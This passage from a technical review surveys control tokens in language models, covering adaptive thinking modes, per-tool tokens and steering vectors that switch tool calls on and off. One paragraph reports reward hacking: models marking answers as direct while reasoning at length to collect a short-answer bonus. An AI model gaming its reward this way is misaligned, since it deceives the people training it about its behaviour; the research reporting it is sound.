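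The control token explains only part of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, Thinkless used its thinking mode for every question, so the token made no difference. The model still used 61% fewer tokens than the base model because reinforcement learning had shortened its reasoning.

Thinkless clearly beats the router on AIME, where the router sent more than half of the problems to the ordinary model. On GSM8K, the router is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. But it rarely chose thinking there, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct alone scores 85.7% with 447 tokens, so the router's lead probably comes from a better model for short answers. On MATH-500, Thinkless uses thinking twice as often as the router but still generates fewer tokens, again because its reasoning is shorter. A cleaner comparison would let the router choose between Thinkless's own two modes.

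### What the think probability measures

On MATH-500, the probability of the think token ranges from almost 0 to 1, with many values in between. Problems with a probability near 0 are mostly direct calculations, and those near 1 involve several conditions or concepts. Fang and colleagues use example problems to support their claim that the result is well calibrated, but showing calibration requires comparing the probabilities with observed frequencies.

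A refusal token's probability should match the share of similar training examples that carry the token, but there is no obvious frequency for a think token's probability to match. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so the best policy is to pick the better mode every time, and the ideal probability is 0 or 1, apart from the effect of the penalty for drifting. A value of 0.6 doesn't mean that thinking helps 60% of the time, and may just reflect how far training had got after 600 updates. The probabilities could still rank questions by how much thinking helps. Forcing each token in turn on every problem would show whether thinking helps more where its probability is higher.

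Two later evaluations disagree about how well Thinkless separates easy questions from hard ones. In one, Xu and colleagues retrained Thinkless on their own models. The 1.5-billion-parameter version answered without reasoning on 71% of MATH-500 and 3% of AIME 2024, and the 7-billion-parameter version on 79% and 14%. Both versions reasoned more often on the harder problems, and the stronger one reasoned less often on both benchmarks, as one would want.

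*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the released Thinkless model and found it much less selective about when to think. The model thought on about 85% of GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, compared with the 13% that Fang and colleagues measured on GSM8K. It thought on 96% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The few answers classed as direct there averaged 9,785 tokens, more than the 6,839 for answers with thinking, so the control tokens also seem to have failed to steer the model's answers.

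The alterations make GSM-Plus harder, but probably not by enough to explain a jump from 13% to 85%. Shim and colleagues used a system prompt to ask every model for a step-by-step solution, which could have made the think token more likely. If so, the token's probability depends on the system prompt as well as the problem, and a developer would need to recheck it after changing the prompt.

### Correct answers that training discourages

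Even with the decoupled objective, training can make correct long answers less likely. Suppose six of the eight answers to a question are short and correct, and the other two are long and correct. With g = 0.5, the average reward is 0.875, so each long answer has an advantage of −0.375. Training then lowers the probability of both long answers, including the reasoning in them.

Xu and colleagues therefore reward only correctness, then add a small bonus to the advantage of correct short answers. Correct long answers keep their original advantage, which can't be negative. The method also gives long answers more weight than GRPO does and boosts the control token. Averaged over MATH-500 and two years of AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 3.7 points more accurate than a version that always thinks and used 40.6% fewer tokens. Retrained Thinkless was 1.5 points less accurate than the always-thinking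 version and used 32.6% fewer tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the new method reduced token use by 43.9% and Thinkless by 41.6%, but the new method was still about four points more accurate than Thinkless.

A bonus for short answers also creates an incentive to cheat. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that begin with the marker for a direct answer, reason at length anyway, and collect the higher reward. In an early training stage of the AutoThink method, "direct" answers to AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for answers with thinking. Qwen3's no-think mode has a similar leakage, but here the reward encourages it. When this happens, the marker's probability is a poor predictor of how much reasoning will follow.

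Thinkless makes this less likely through its large supervised warm-up, which Gan and colleagues consider too resource-intensive. For each question, they instead limit direct answers to twice the average length of the clean solutions the model normally writes after a thinking block, since a direct answer should be about as long as those solutions. If the solutions average 300 tokens, a direct answer over 600 tokens gets a reward of −2 even if it is correct. Within the limit, a direct answer earns 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, while an answer with thinking earns 1 or 0.

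The method roughly halved token use compared with the base models and improved accuracy. On every test, fewer than 10% of direct answers contained hidden reasoning. But the rewards also change when the model should think. Leaving the length limit aside, thinking now has the higher expected reward when p_t > 3p_s − 1. For a question that the model can't solve in either mode, the expected reward is 0 with thinking and −1 without, so the model learns to generate thousands of tokens on such questions. Thinkless's reward gives both modes the same expected value in that case.

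### When2Think: how long to think as well as whether

*When2Think*, from September 2026, trains the model to adjust the length of its reasoning. It also keeps the model from losing either mode, reasoning or answering directly, during training. The model skips reasoning by closing its thinking block as soon as it opens, so the closing tag acts as the control token and the vocabulary needs no new item.

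To prevent collapse, the training program starts half of the answers to each question in one mode and half in the other, regardless of which mode the model would have chosen. It then reweights the results to correct for this. The method comes from AdaptThink, an earlier system for learning the same choice.

The reward depends on how hard each question is for a reference model, which answers it 16 times in advance. Let α now be 0.9 times the share of those answers that were correct, and τ their average length. The reward is

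correct · (1 + 0.05 · λ) − α

where "correct" is 1 or 0. For a direct answer, λ is 1. For an answer with thinking, λ = exp(−α · length / τ), so the bonus shrinks as the answer gets longer, and shrinks faster on easy questions.

Take an answer with thinking of average length. If the reference model always solves the question, α is 0.9 and λ is 0.41. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, α is 0.09 and λ is 0.91, so a long answer loses almost none of the bonus. Since the final −α is the same in both modes, thinking pays when

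p_t / p_s > 1.05 / (1 + 0.05 · λ)

This ratio is about 1.03 for the easy question and 1.004 for the hard one, compared with 1.33 in Thinkless. *When2Think* therefore gives up very little accuracy to save tokens, and it should choose to think more often.

Shim and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model that Fang and colleagues used. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in at least one of three attempts and the average number of tokens per answer. DeepScaleR-Preview is a reasoning model trained on the same problems without a choice of modes.

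| Model | GSM-Plus | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.4%; 590 | 46.0%; 14,195 | 32.0%; 12,616 |
| DeepScaleR-Preview | 85.4%; 1,358 | 58.0%; 8,473 | 39.3%; 8,074 |
| Thinkless | 85.8%; 1,799 | 46.7%; 11,023 | 33.3%; 11,056 |
| When2Think | 85.7%; 1,052 | 56.0%; 10,236 | 40.0%; 9,549 |
| When2Think without balanced sampling | 86.8%; 1,652 | 57.3%; 10,046 | 40.0%; 9,846 |

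On AIME 2024, *When2Think* gained 10 points over the base model with 27.9% fewer tokens. It chose to think on every AIME problem in both years, so the gain did not come from choosing between modes. DeepScaleR-Preview did about as well on both tests with fewer tokens.

Choosing whether to think matters on easier problems. With balanced sampling, the model used 36% fewer tokens on GSM-Plus and lost only about one point of accuracy. On MATH-500, where problems are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, the model used thinking in about 20% of its answers at the easiest level and more than 70% at the hardest. At the easiest level, it used about half as many tokens as the base model and was more accurate.

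The best evidence that the control token classifies well comes from OlympiadBench. *When2Think* answered about 15% of the problems directly. Within three attempts, it solved 90.5% of these, compared with 57.5% of the problems on which it chose to think. Direct mode is normally weaker, so the model must have been choosing it for problems it could already solve.

### Outside mathematics

Fang and colleagues trained and tested Thinkless only on mathematics, and list other subjects as future work. *When2Think* also trained its model on mathematics, but Shim and colleagues tested the model on 1,300 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. Its learned choice of when to think hardly transferred to subjects other than mathematics, where it thought on 97% of the easy questions and 99% of the hard ones. In economics, health, history, law and philosophy, it thought every time.

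Even on this test's mathematics questions, the share rose only from 64% for the easy group to 70% for the hard group, while accuracy fell from 90.0% to 37.3%. The control over length transferred better. Averaged over all subjects, *When2Think* used 8% to 16% fewer tokens than the base model and was 3 to 5 points more accurate.

The narrow training data may be the cause, because models can learn when to think in other areas. *Think or Not?* trained models on tasks that included answering questions about images and operating apps. Their outputs were up to 90% shorter than those of models trained with plain GRPO, with no loss of performance.

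Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained models to answer questions about documents and charts. Plain GRPO again collapsed into direct answers. They therefore gave the control token its own reward, based on its entropy H, which is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. The main part of the reward is

w · [(1 − a) · H + a · (1 − H)]

During training, a rises from near 0 to near 1. The reward first favours an even split between the two modes, so that the model tries both on every question, and later favours a firm choice of one. The weight w is larger for the mode that has been more accurate on that question, with some adjustments.

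Both phases are necessary. When the reward favoured an even split throughout, the model thought more often on the easy ChartQA test (76%) than on the hard OCR-Reasoning test (48%). When the reward favoured certainty throughout, the model never thought at all.

Wang and colleagues also forced each mode on the finished model, which directly tests its choices. If the control token were unrelated to which mode suits a question, the model's accuracy when choosing for itself would fall between its accuracies in the two forced modes.

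| Test | Always direct | Always thinking | Model chooses | Share with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% | 24% |
| CharXiv, descriptive questions | 82.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 11% |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 55.2% | 56.2% | 56.7% | 27% |
| OCR-Reasoning | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.5% | 62% |

The model's own choice beat both forced modes on these four tests and matched or beat the better one on four others. Most margins are below one point, so any single result could be noise, but the consistency suggests the model picks the right mode somewhat more often than chance.

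The method is meant to let the model discover when to think without human judgements of difficulty. No one labels individual questions, but the adjustments to w include hand-written rules, such as favouring thinking when both modes do badly and direct answers when both do well. When Wang and colleagues varied the cut-offs in these rules, the share of ChartQA questions with thinking ranged from 3% to 24%, while accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.1%. A low probability of thinking can therefore reflect the developer's settings as much as the difficulty of the question.

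## Giving each tool its own token

A model like Thinkless chooses between two control tokens once per reply, but a model with a separate token for each outside program it can use has to choose among dozens or even thousands of them at every word. *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design, with tokens for arithmetic operations, database queries and household actions.

### New rows on a frozen model

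ToolkenGPT freezes the language model, so training changes none of its existing weights. It only adds one row per tool to the output matrix. If h is the last layer's vector at the current position, W the existing output matrix and W_T the matrix of tool rows, then

p(next token) = softmax([W; W_T] · h)

A single softmax therefore assigns probabilities to both words and tools. Each tool adds one vector, which has 5,120 numbers in LLaMA-13B, so 234 tools add about 1.2 million parameters, or roughly 0.01% of the model.

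The training examples are texts that contain a tool's result. In "the area is 256 square feet", for instance, a squaring tool produced 256 from 16. Hao and colleagues pair each text with a parallel sequence of targets:

| Text | the | area | is | 2 | 5 | 6 | square | feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | the | area | is | squaring tool | masked | masked | square | feet |

The model reads the text and learns to predict the targets. After "is", the target is the tool's token. The loss excludes the remaining digits because the tool will supply them.

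With everything else frozen, this amounts to logistic regression on the model's final vectors. For tool k, the gradient of the loss at each unmasked position is

(p_k − y_k) · h

where y_k is 1 if tool k is the target and 0 otherwise. Positions where the tool belongs pull its row towards h, and all others push it away in proportion to the probability the tool wrongly received.

Training the tool tokens is fast because no gradient has to pass through the model's layers. For LLaMA-7B and 13 arithmetic tools, it took two minutes on one consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter took 40 minutes on eight data-centre cards and solved 62% of one-step problems, compared with 55% for the tool tokens.

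### A call from start to finish

Suppose the text so far is "Each crate holds 48 bottles, so 37 crates hold", and the model gives four candidates these invented logits:

| Candidate | Logit | Probability without tools | Probability with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiply (tool) | 5 | – | 70% |
| "1" | 4 | 95% | 26% |
| add (tool) | 2 | – | 3% |
| "about" | 1 | 5% | 1% |

The tools take most of the probability, but "1" is still 20 times as likely as "about". Removing the tool rows would restore the original model exactly. With greedy decoding, the call goes as follows:

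1. The model picks the multiply token, and the software pauses the text.
2. The software gives the same model a new prompt, with a few examples of multiplication calls followed by the text so far.
3. The model fills in the arguments, 37 and 48.
4. The software runs the multiplication and writes 1,776 into the original text, and the model continues from there.

The token classifies through its probability, which determines which tool is selected. It also steers the model, because it determines which examples are in the context while the model writes the arguments. If the add token had been selected, the context would have contained examples of addition, and the text would probably have continued with 85.

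But the surrounding software does nearly all of this steering. The tool token has no input embedding, so the model never receives it as input, only the examples and then the result. A refuse token, by contrast, stays in the text, and the network uses it when generating the rest of the reply.

Hao and colleagues' ablation roughly shows how much each job contributes. In ReAct, their main baseline, the model follows examples in its prompt and writes the tool's name as ordinary text. Showing the model examples of the chosen tool before it wrote the arguments raised ReAct's accuracy on one-step problems from 57% to 60%. ToolkenGPT reached 73%, so most of its advantage came from better decisions about when to call a tool and which one to call.

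### Arithmetic, facts and household plans

The arithmetic tests used LLaMA-33B, except for the ChatGPT baseline, which had no tools. GSM8K-XL is a version of the GSM8K school mathematics test with much larger numbers.

| Method | GSM8K-XL, 4 tools | One-step problems, 13 tools | Multi-step problems, 13 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17% | 55% | 9% |
| Written reasoning, no tools | 18% | 20% | 3% |
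| ReAct | 32% | 57% | 6% |
| ToolkenGPT | 33% | 73% | 15% |

The tokens made almost no difference with four tools but helped a lot with 13. The comparison with 13 tools favours the tokens, though, because each was trained on 47 examples, while ReAct's prompt had room for only five example calls in total and so couldn't demonstrate every tool.

The second experiment turned 234 relations in the Wikidata knowledge base into tools, such as one that takes a competition and returns its winner. LLaMA-13B answered only about 20% of the questions from memory. Its prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens, enough to demonstrate at most 30 relations, and accuracy dropped sharply when the test required more. ToolkenGPT did better at every number of tools tested.

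The size of the improvement depended on the training data. On a test with 30 relations, training on 40 examples per tool from the dataset's own training set gave 95% accuracy, while training on 40 examples per tool written by ChatGPT gave 52%. The dataset generates every question about a relation from one template, such as "Who is the winner of [S]?", so the 95% probably comes from recognizing familiar wording. The 52% is a better estimate of how well the tokens would handle real users' questions.

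In the third experiment, the model planned household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome, using tokens for 25 verbs, 32 objects and the end of the plan. ToolkenGPT succeeded on 68% of 50 test tasks, compared with 20% for a model prompted with three example plans and 38% for the best other baseline. The baselines made errors such as telling the agent to sit on the desk, which the simulator doesn't allow. ToolkenGPT had learned from its 247 training tasks to choose the chair.

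### Calls in the wrong place

A frozen model can make calls too early. Yakovlev, Nikolenko and Bout (2024) found in *Toolken+* that ToolkenGPT calls tools too often. In one of their examples, Geb's age is 10 less than half of Haley's, and Haley is 26. The model correctly halved 26 to get 13 and wrote "So Geb is", but then chose the add token and got 23 instead of 3.

The likely reason is that the model's vector at "is" was trained only to help predict the text that follows. If the sentence continues with "10 less than that", the model doesn't need to choose subtraction yet. But a tool token at this position forces it to choose an operation immediately.

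Yakovlev and colleagues added a second set of tool rows, plus a reject token that cancels the call and returns the model to ordinary text. They trained it on positions where ToolkenGPT had wrongly called a tool. These positions serve much the same purpose as contrast examples for a refusal token. In the Geb problem, the model now rejected the early call, wrote "10 less than that, which means he is" and then correctly chose subtraction.

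The gains from the reject token were small. Vicuna-7B scored 16.2% on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt and no tools, 16.9% with ToolkenGPT and 18.8% with the reject token. Llama2-13B-chat scored 10.3%, 8.8% and 9.6% in the same three settings, so tools lowered its accuracy even with the reject token.

ToolkenGPT also can't use a tool's documentation to choose between similar tools, because a row contains only what training put there. Yakovlev and colleagues therefore had the model read the descriptions of the five most probable tools before making its final choice. In a test with about 200 tools, the model chose correctly 1.6 to 5 percentage points more often but took about three times as long.

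### Starting from the tool's name

Every tool row needs training examples, so a developer can't add a tool just by writing a description. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, tried to get more out of the examples. They start each tool's row at W_0, the average of the output rows for the words in its name or description, and add a penalty for moving away from it:

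loss = prediction loss + λ · ‖W_T − W_0‖²

Before training, the add tool therefore has the same logit as the word "add". That is a sensible start, but a model would rarely write "add" where the result of an addition belongs, so training still has to change the tool's row.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K-XL with three sizes of LLaMA-2.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 14.6% | 25.2% | 51.2% |
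| ToolkenGPT | 14.0% | 21.7% | 47.9% |
| Re-initialised tokens | 15.5% | 28.5% | 54.2% |

The new method did best at every model size. ReAct also beat the original ToolkenGPT at every size, whereas Hao and colleagues had reported a narrow lead for ToolkenGPT. On the 13-tool problems, the 70B model solved 65% of the one-step set with re-initialised tokens and 60% with ToolkenGPT. On the multi-step set, ReAct came first with 17.6%, and the other two methods scored 16.2% and 14.7%, but each score is only about one question from the next. On VirtualHome, the new method improved on ToolkenGPT by two tasks out of 50 with the 13B model and by one with the 70B model.

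Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty rather than from the starting point. Starting from the tools' names instead of unrelated words such as "one" and "two" raised the 13B model's GSM8K-XL accuracy from 23.1% to 23.2%, and the 70B model's from 45.3% to 46.8%. Strengthening the penalty by increasing λ from 0.00001 to 0.001 raised the 13B model's accuracy from 23.2% to 28.7%. But on the one-step problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 55% to 45% or 48% when λ reached 0.01.

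Li and colleagues' method makes the tokens more accurate, but it still needs the same training demonstrations as ToolkenGPT.

### A vocabulary with 47,000 tools

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ToolGen*, scaled the idea up to ToolBench, a collection of 46,985 functions offered by real web services. They gave each function a token, which increased Llama-3-8B's vocabulary from 128,256 tokens to 175,241. This time they trained the whole model. It learned first to produce each tool's token from the tool's documentation, then to produce the relevant tokens from users' requests, and finally to carry out complete tasks.

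When ToolGen works on a task, it writes a short thought and then a tool token. While the model is choosing a tool, the software blocks everything except tool tokens, so the model can't choose a tool that doesn't exist. The software then fetches the tool's documentation, which the model reads before writing the arguments. The tool token stays in the text, so it can influence the model directly, but the documentation still supplies most of the guidance.

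Giving each tool its own token causes two problems at this scale. The vocabulary grows with every tool, and because related tools share no tokens, what the model learns about a weather service doesn't carry over to an air-quality service. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead represents each tool as a short sequence of shared codes. With L positions and K codes for each, L · K new tokens can represent up to K^L tools. In principle, two positions with 217 codes each are enough for all of ToolBench, with 434 new tokens instead of 46,985. Training pushes tools that often appear in the same tasks towards similar codes.

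| Measure | One tool | Several tools, one category | Several tools, different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct, ToolGen | 88.5% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| First choice correct, ToolWeaver | 91.2% | 89.8% | 88.0% |
| Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini with a search system | 52.3% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Tasks completed, ToolGen | 53.0% | 45.1% | 36.3% |
| Tasks completed, ToolWeaver | 53.2% | 44.0% | 52.2% |

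Shared codes made a large difference only in the last column, where tasks combine tools from different categories. One would expect information about which tools go together to matter most for these tasks.

ToolGen and ToolWeaver both damaged the model's ordinary language ability. Llama-3-8B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.3 to 104.5 after ToolGen's training and to 25.4 after ToolWeaver's. ToolWeaver adds far fewer tokens but still quadrupled perplexity, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused part of the damage. Summaries suffered much less. On one set of news articles, an automatic quality score fell from 85.4 to 82.9 with ToolGen and to 85.1 with ToolWeaver. ToolkenGPT avoids this problem because it keeps the model frozen, and its developer can remove the tool rows at any time.

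A sequence of tool tokens can also represent a whole plan. *GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write such sequences and teaches it which tools may follow which. With Llama-3.2-3B, it produced exactly the right sequence for 41.8% of the ToolBench tasks, compared with 33.0% for ToolGen's method, and it led by 5 to 7 points on three other sets. Each tool token in a plan is part of the context for the next one, so it helps steer the model's choice of later tools.

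### Recognising a request without knowing the tool

A model can score highly on retrieval without having learned what its tools do. The requests in ToolBench are long and spell out every detail. For *ToolSense*, Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 more realistic requests, which are shorter and often vaguer, and trained Gemma 3 4B with ToolGen's method. A correct tool was among the model's top 50 candidates for 95.7% of the standard single-tool requests, but for only 43.8% of the realistic ones. On the realistic requests, an ordinary text-embedding search with no training on these tools scored 55.6%, and the best of their models, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, scored only slightly higher at 57.0%.

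In another test, the model answered four-option questions about what a tool does, with the tool's token in the question. Gemma answered 55.4% correctly after learning the documentation, but only 31.4% after learning to retrieve tools, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. It could still classify familiar kinds of requests by producing the tool's token, but it had lost most of what it knew about the tool when it read the token. This depends on the base model, since versions of Qwen3.5-4B with one token per tool still scored 62% to 74%.

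Training on realistic requests raised the realistic score from 43.8% to 87.8%, but lowered the standard score from 95.7% to 86.6% and the four-option score to 26.0%. The tokens' probabilities therefore depend heavily on the wording of the training requests, much as in Hao and colleagues' experiment with Wikidata.

Splitting a tool's name into two tokens, one for the service and one for the function, lowered Gemma's realistic score from 43.2% to 27.1%. This doesn't contradict the results for ToolWeaver, whose codes are learned from how people use the tools. Fang and colleagues also found that simpler hierarchies were no better than one token per tool.

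### Why most models read about their tools instead

Most chat models released in 2025 and 2026 rely on descriptions of the available tools in the prompt, rather than a separate token for each tool. *ToolDreamer* (2025) gives the usual format as a structured list of the tool's arguments, their data types and their purpose. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) explains that the model then writes the tool's name and arguments as text, and the software runs the call and adds the result to the context.

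The main reason is probably that a model's developer can't know which tools its users will connect. A company can add a tool by writing a paragraph in the prompt, and edit that paragraph if the tool changes. *LoSemB* (2025) points out that with one token per tool, someone has to extend the vocabulary and train the documentation into the model. Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't do that. Su, Zhang and colleagues add in *Toolscaler* that such tokens generalise poorly to new or rarely used tools.

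The original argument for tool tokens has also weakened, because prompts can now be longer. Hao and colleagues worked with a limit of 2,048 tokens, but by 2024, Wang and colleagues could put 2,000 tools into a single GPT-4o prompt as a baseline. All of ToolBench still wouldn't fit, since it would take 4.7 million tokens at 100 tokens per description, so a search system first has to pick out a few candidates.

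Individual tokens make more sense for a small, fixed set of tools. *AGR* (2026), a search system that can look up information such as a user's past behaviour, has one token for each tool and turns each result into a token. The model has to read the result token to benefit from the call, so the input embedding matters here, unlike in ToolkenGPT.

Models that read tool descriptions can still use a single control token to mark the start of a call to any tool. *Toolformer* (2023) used an existing bracket symbol as this marker to avoid changing the vocabulary. The marker's probability measures only whether the model is about to call a tool, and the model chooses the tool in the text that follows.

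## The token that decides between calling a tool and answering

A model whose prompt describes its tools has to decide whether to call any of them before it picks one. Chen and colleagues trained a model to start every reply with one of two control tokens, one for using a tool and one for answering directly. Many chat models now have a similar mechanism, because they open every tool call with the same special token.

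### Negative examples made by deleting a function

Datasets for function calling contain few examples in which the model should leave the available functions alone. Writing more of them takes work, because each one needs a suitable reply. The decision tokens make them almost free. Take a training example in which the prompt lists functions A, B and C, and the correct reply calls A. Chen and colleagues delete A from the list and make the answer token the whole target. The loss on the new example is then a single term:

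− log p(answer token | prompt without A)

Such an example trains the model only to classify. The model learns to write direct answers from other data, so at run time it continues after the answer token. The method assumes that B and C can't help. If the list contains two weather services, the other could still handle the request after one is deleted, so the label would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Breeze-7B, a version of Mistral 7B adapted to Traditional Chinese, on 110,000 ordinary instructions and 110,000 function-calling examples. They tried two prompt formats, one with the function descriptions in their own section and one with them inside the system prompt. In the table, correct abstention is how often the model called no function when the prompt offered only irrelevant ones. Call accuracy comes from separate prompts that need a call.

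| Training | Own section: correct abstention | Own section: call accuracy | System prompt: correct abstention | System prompt: call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decision tokens | 49.6% | 85.3% | 39.6% | 85.9% |
| Decision tokens | 37.5% | 85.3% | 47.5% | 84.6% |
| Decision tokens and 1,000 negative examples | 57.5% | 84.8% | 65.4% | 83.4% |

On their own, the tokens made abstention worse in one format and better in the other. All the abstention rates are multiples of 1/240, so the test probably has 240 prompts, and the changes would be a loss of 29 prompts in the first format and a gain of 19 in the second. A difference of 19 between two training runs could plausibly be due to chance, so it is safest to assume that the tokens alone have no reliable benefit.

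The negative examples helped in both formats, by 20 and 18 percentage points over the tokens alone, but slightly reduced call accuracy. The data therefore seem to matter more than the tokens, which mainly make the data easier to produce. The experiment can't fully separate their effects, because Chen and colleagues didn't train a model on the same negative examples without the tokens, which would have required 1,000 written replies.

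The tokens may need this data because the original training set allows a shortcut. In most of that set, a prompt that lists functions leads to a call and a prompt without functions leads to an answer, so a model can predict the right token from whether the prompt lists functions. The negative examples break this shortcut by keeping the request the same and changing only the list. Contrast examples play a similar role for a refusal token.

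The improvement carried over poorly to Traditional Chinese. On a translation of the test, the models trained with tokens and negative examples abstained correctly on only 36.7% of the prompts in one format and 47.1% in the other. Chen and colleagues added about 18,000 translated function-calling examples and 200 translated negative ones. Call accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points, but correct abstention rose to 41.3% in the first format and fell to 45.8% in the second.

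A model can also learn the decision without special tokens. Earlier in 2024, in *Look Before You Leap*, Gui, Li and colleagues had also left out the right tool. They trained Llama 2 models to say in ordinary text whether to look for a tool and whether any of the tools on offer is suitable. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 98.6% of the time on the first judgment and 88.2% on the second.

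The 98.6% probably overstates how well the model decides when to call a tool. The requests that need no tool came from a general chat dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the others from tool descriptions, so a model could tell them apart by style. The second question is closer to what Chen and colleagues tested. About 40% of the test examples had no suitable tool, so a model that always called one would have scored about 60%. With examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 58.2% and GPT-4 87.6%. The tests differ too much to rank the two methods, but 3,460 negative examples in plain text were clearly enough to teach a model to abstain.

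### Prompts that differ in one verb

When Qwen3's thinking mode is off, the first token of its reply is either the call token or the start of an ordinary answer, so that token shows whether the model has chosen to call a tool. Mistral's models and IBM's Granite models have equivalent tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss chooses between output channels instead, so *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) scores its decision by comparing the probabilities of two routes.

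Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used the call token to study how Qwen3-8B makes the decision. Agent prompts are hard to analyse because they combine role instructions, tool descriptions, a template for formatting calls, and the user's request. Gong and colleagues found that changing a single verb in the request could be enough to change the first token. Their prompts offer the model a tool for writing files. The model calls the tool when the request begins with "Save the function body", but replies in text when "Save" is replaced with "Explore".

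They built 500 such pairs of prompts that differ only in the verb, with verbs like "write", "build" and "complete" on one side and "discuss", "review" and "study" on the other. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, then used 300 for analysis and held out 200 for testing.

To find where in the network the verb has its effect, they used activation patching:

1. Run the model on the "save" prompt and store its residual-stream vectors.
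2. Run it on the "explore" prompt, but replace the vector at one layer and one position with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the call token now ranks first.

In the early layers, replacing the vector works at the position of the verb. In later layers, it works at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts its first token. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the vector there produced a tool call on every held-out "explore" prompt.

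### A vector that switches calls on and off

At this layer and position, Gong and colleagues subtracted the text prompt's vector from the call prompt's in each pair and averaged the differences to get a vector μ, much as researchers compute a refusal direction. Adding μ on the held-out text prompts raised the share of calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on the call prompts lowered the share from 100% to 0%.

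The call token's average logit was 32.28 on the call prompts and 25.11 on the text prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ raised the logit by 7.39 and subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48, so each shift was slightly larger than the gap. The scores were perfect partly because the dataset excluded prompts on which the verb had little effect. In a separate test at the same layer, adding a random vector of the same length led to calls on 18.7% of the text prompts, while subtracting one stopped only 2.3% of the calls.

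The vector also works outside code. After adjusting its length, Gong and colleagues used it to switch calls on and off in every test prompt for web search, database queries and email. It worked too on requests that contain no instruction, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". Subtracting the vector at its original length stopped 93.1% of the calls that such requests had triggered.

Chen, Siu and colleagues found a similar direction without paired prompts. They ranked a few thousand questions by the log-probability of the call token, then subtracted the average vector of the lowest-ranked questions from that of the highest-ranked. Adding twice this difference at layer 22 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised its call rate from 7% to 82%. The model still mostly picked sensible tools. All calls on factual questions went to the search tool, 99% of those on arithmetic to the calculator,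 and 90% of those on string and date problems to Python.

The way the push is applied matters as well as its size. When Chen, Siu and colleagues set the component along their direction to the same high value on every question, the Qwen3 model's call rate reached only 16%. They suggest that this erases the differences between questions that the model relies on to decide whether to call a tool. The effect may also be weaker in older, smaller models. When *ASA* (2026) added a comparable direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of triggering a tool rose by only about 5 percentage points.

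### Long agent sessions

A real agent makes this decision many times, in a context full of earlier messages and tool results. Gong and colleagues therefore tested their vectors on conversations from τ²-Bench, a benchmark for agents that talk to users over many turns, without recalculating the vectors. For Qwen3-8B, the contexts ran from about 5,400 to 15,700 tokens and offered 16 to 43 tools. The table shows the share of decisions that changed for each of the seven models they studied.

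| Model | Text turns that became calls | Calls suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.0% | 91.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 45.0% | 95.5% |

Random vectors almost never created a call and usually suppressed very few, so the effect is real. But control was perfect in the short prompts and is far from perfect here, and the effect is lopsided in a different way for each model. In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector raised the call token's logit by 19.4 on average, compared with 7.4 in the short prompts, while subtracting it lowered the logit by only 5.6. A developer who wanted to set an agent's call rate this way would have to measure the effect in the agent's own conversations.

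These figures also describe only the first token of a turn. Gong and colleagues did not check whether the resulting calls used a suitable tool, had valid arguments or moved the task forward. If an agent was about to ask the user for an account number, a call made in place of that question would probably contain a made-up number.

### A format that makes calling the default

The vector does little to explain why the model leans towards calling a tool in the first place, so Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to find out. Their neutral requests use verbs such as "handle" and "process", and their analysis requests use verbs such as "discuss". The table gives the average probability of the call token.

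| Parts of the prompt before the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 0.849 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.952 | 0.411 |
| Format template only | 1.000 | 0.995 |

The last row is the most striking because the prompt describes no tool, yet the model almost always starts to call one. The format template contains the call token and an instruction to wrap each call in it. In training, this template presumably appeared wherever tools were available, so it became a strong cue for a call. The tool description makes the model more selective, since it widens the difference between neutral and analysis requests.

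The default applies only when there is a task. Empty messages, greetings and unrelated questions never led to a tool call with the full prompt. A coding task without a verb led to one 32.3% of the time, and adding a neutral verb raised this to 86.7%.

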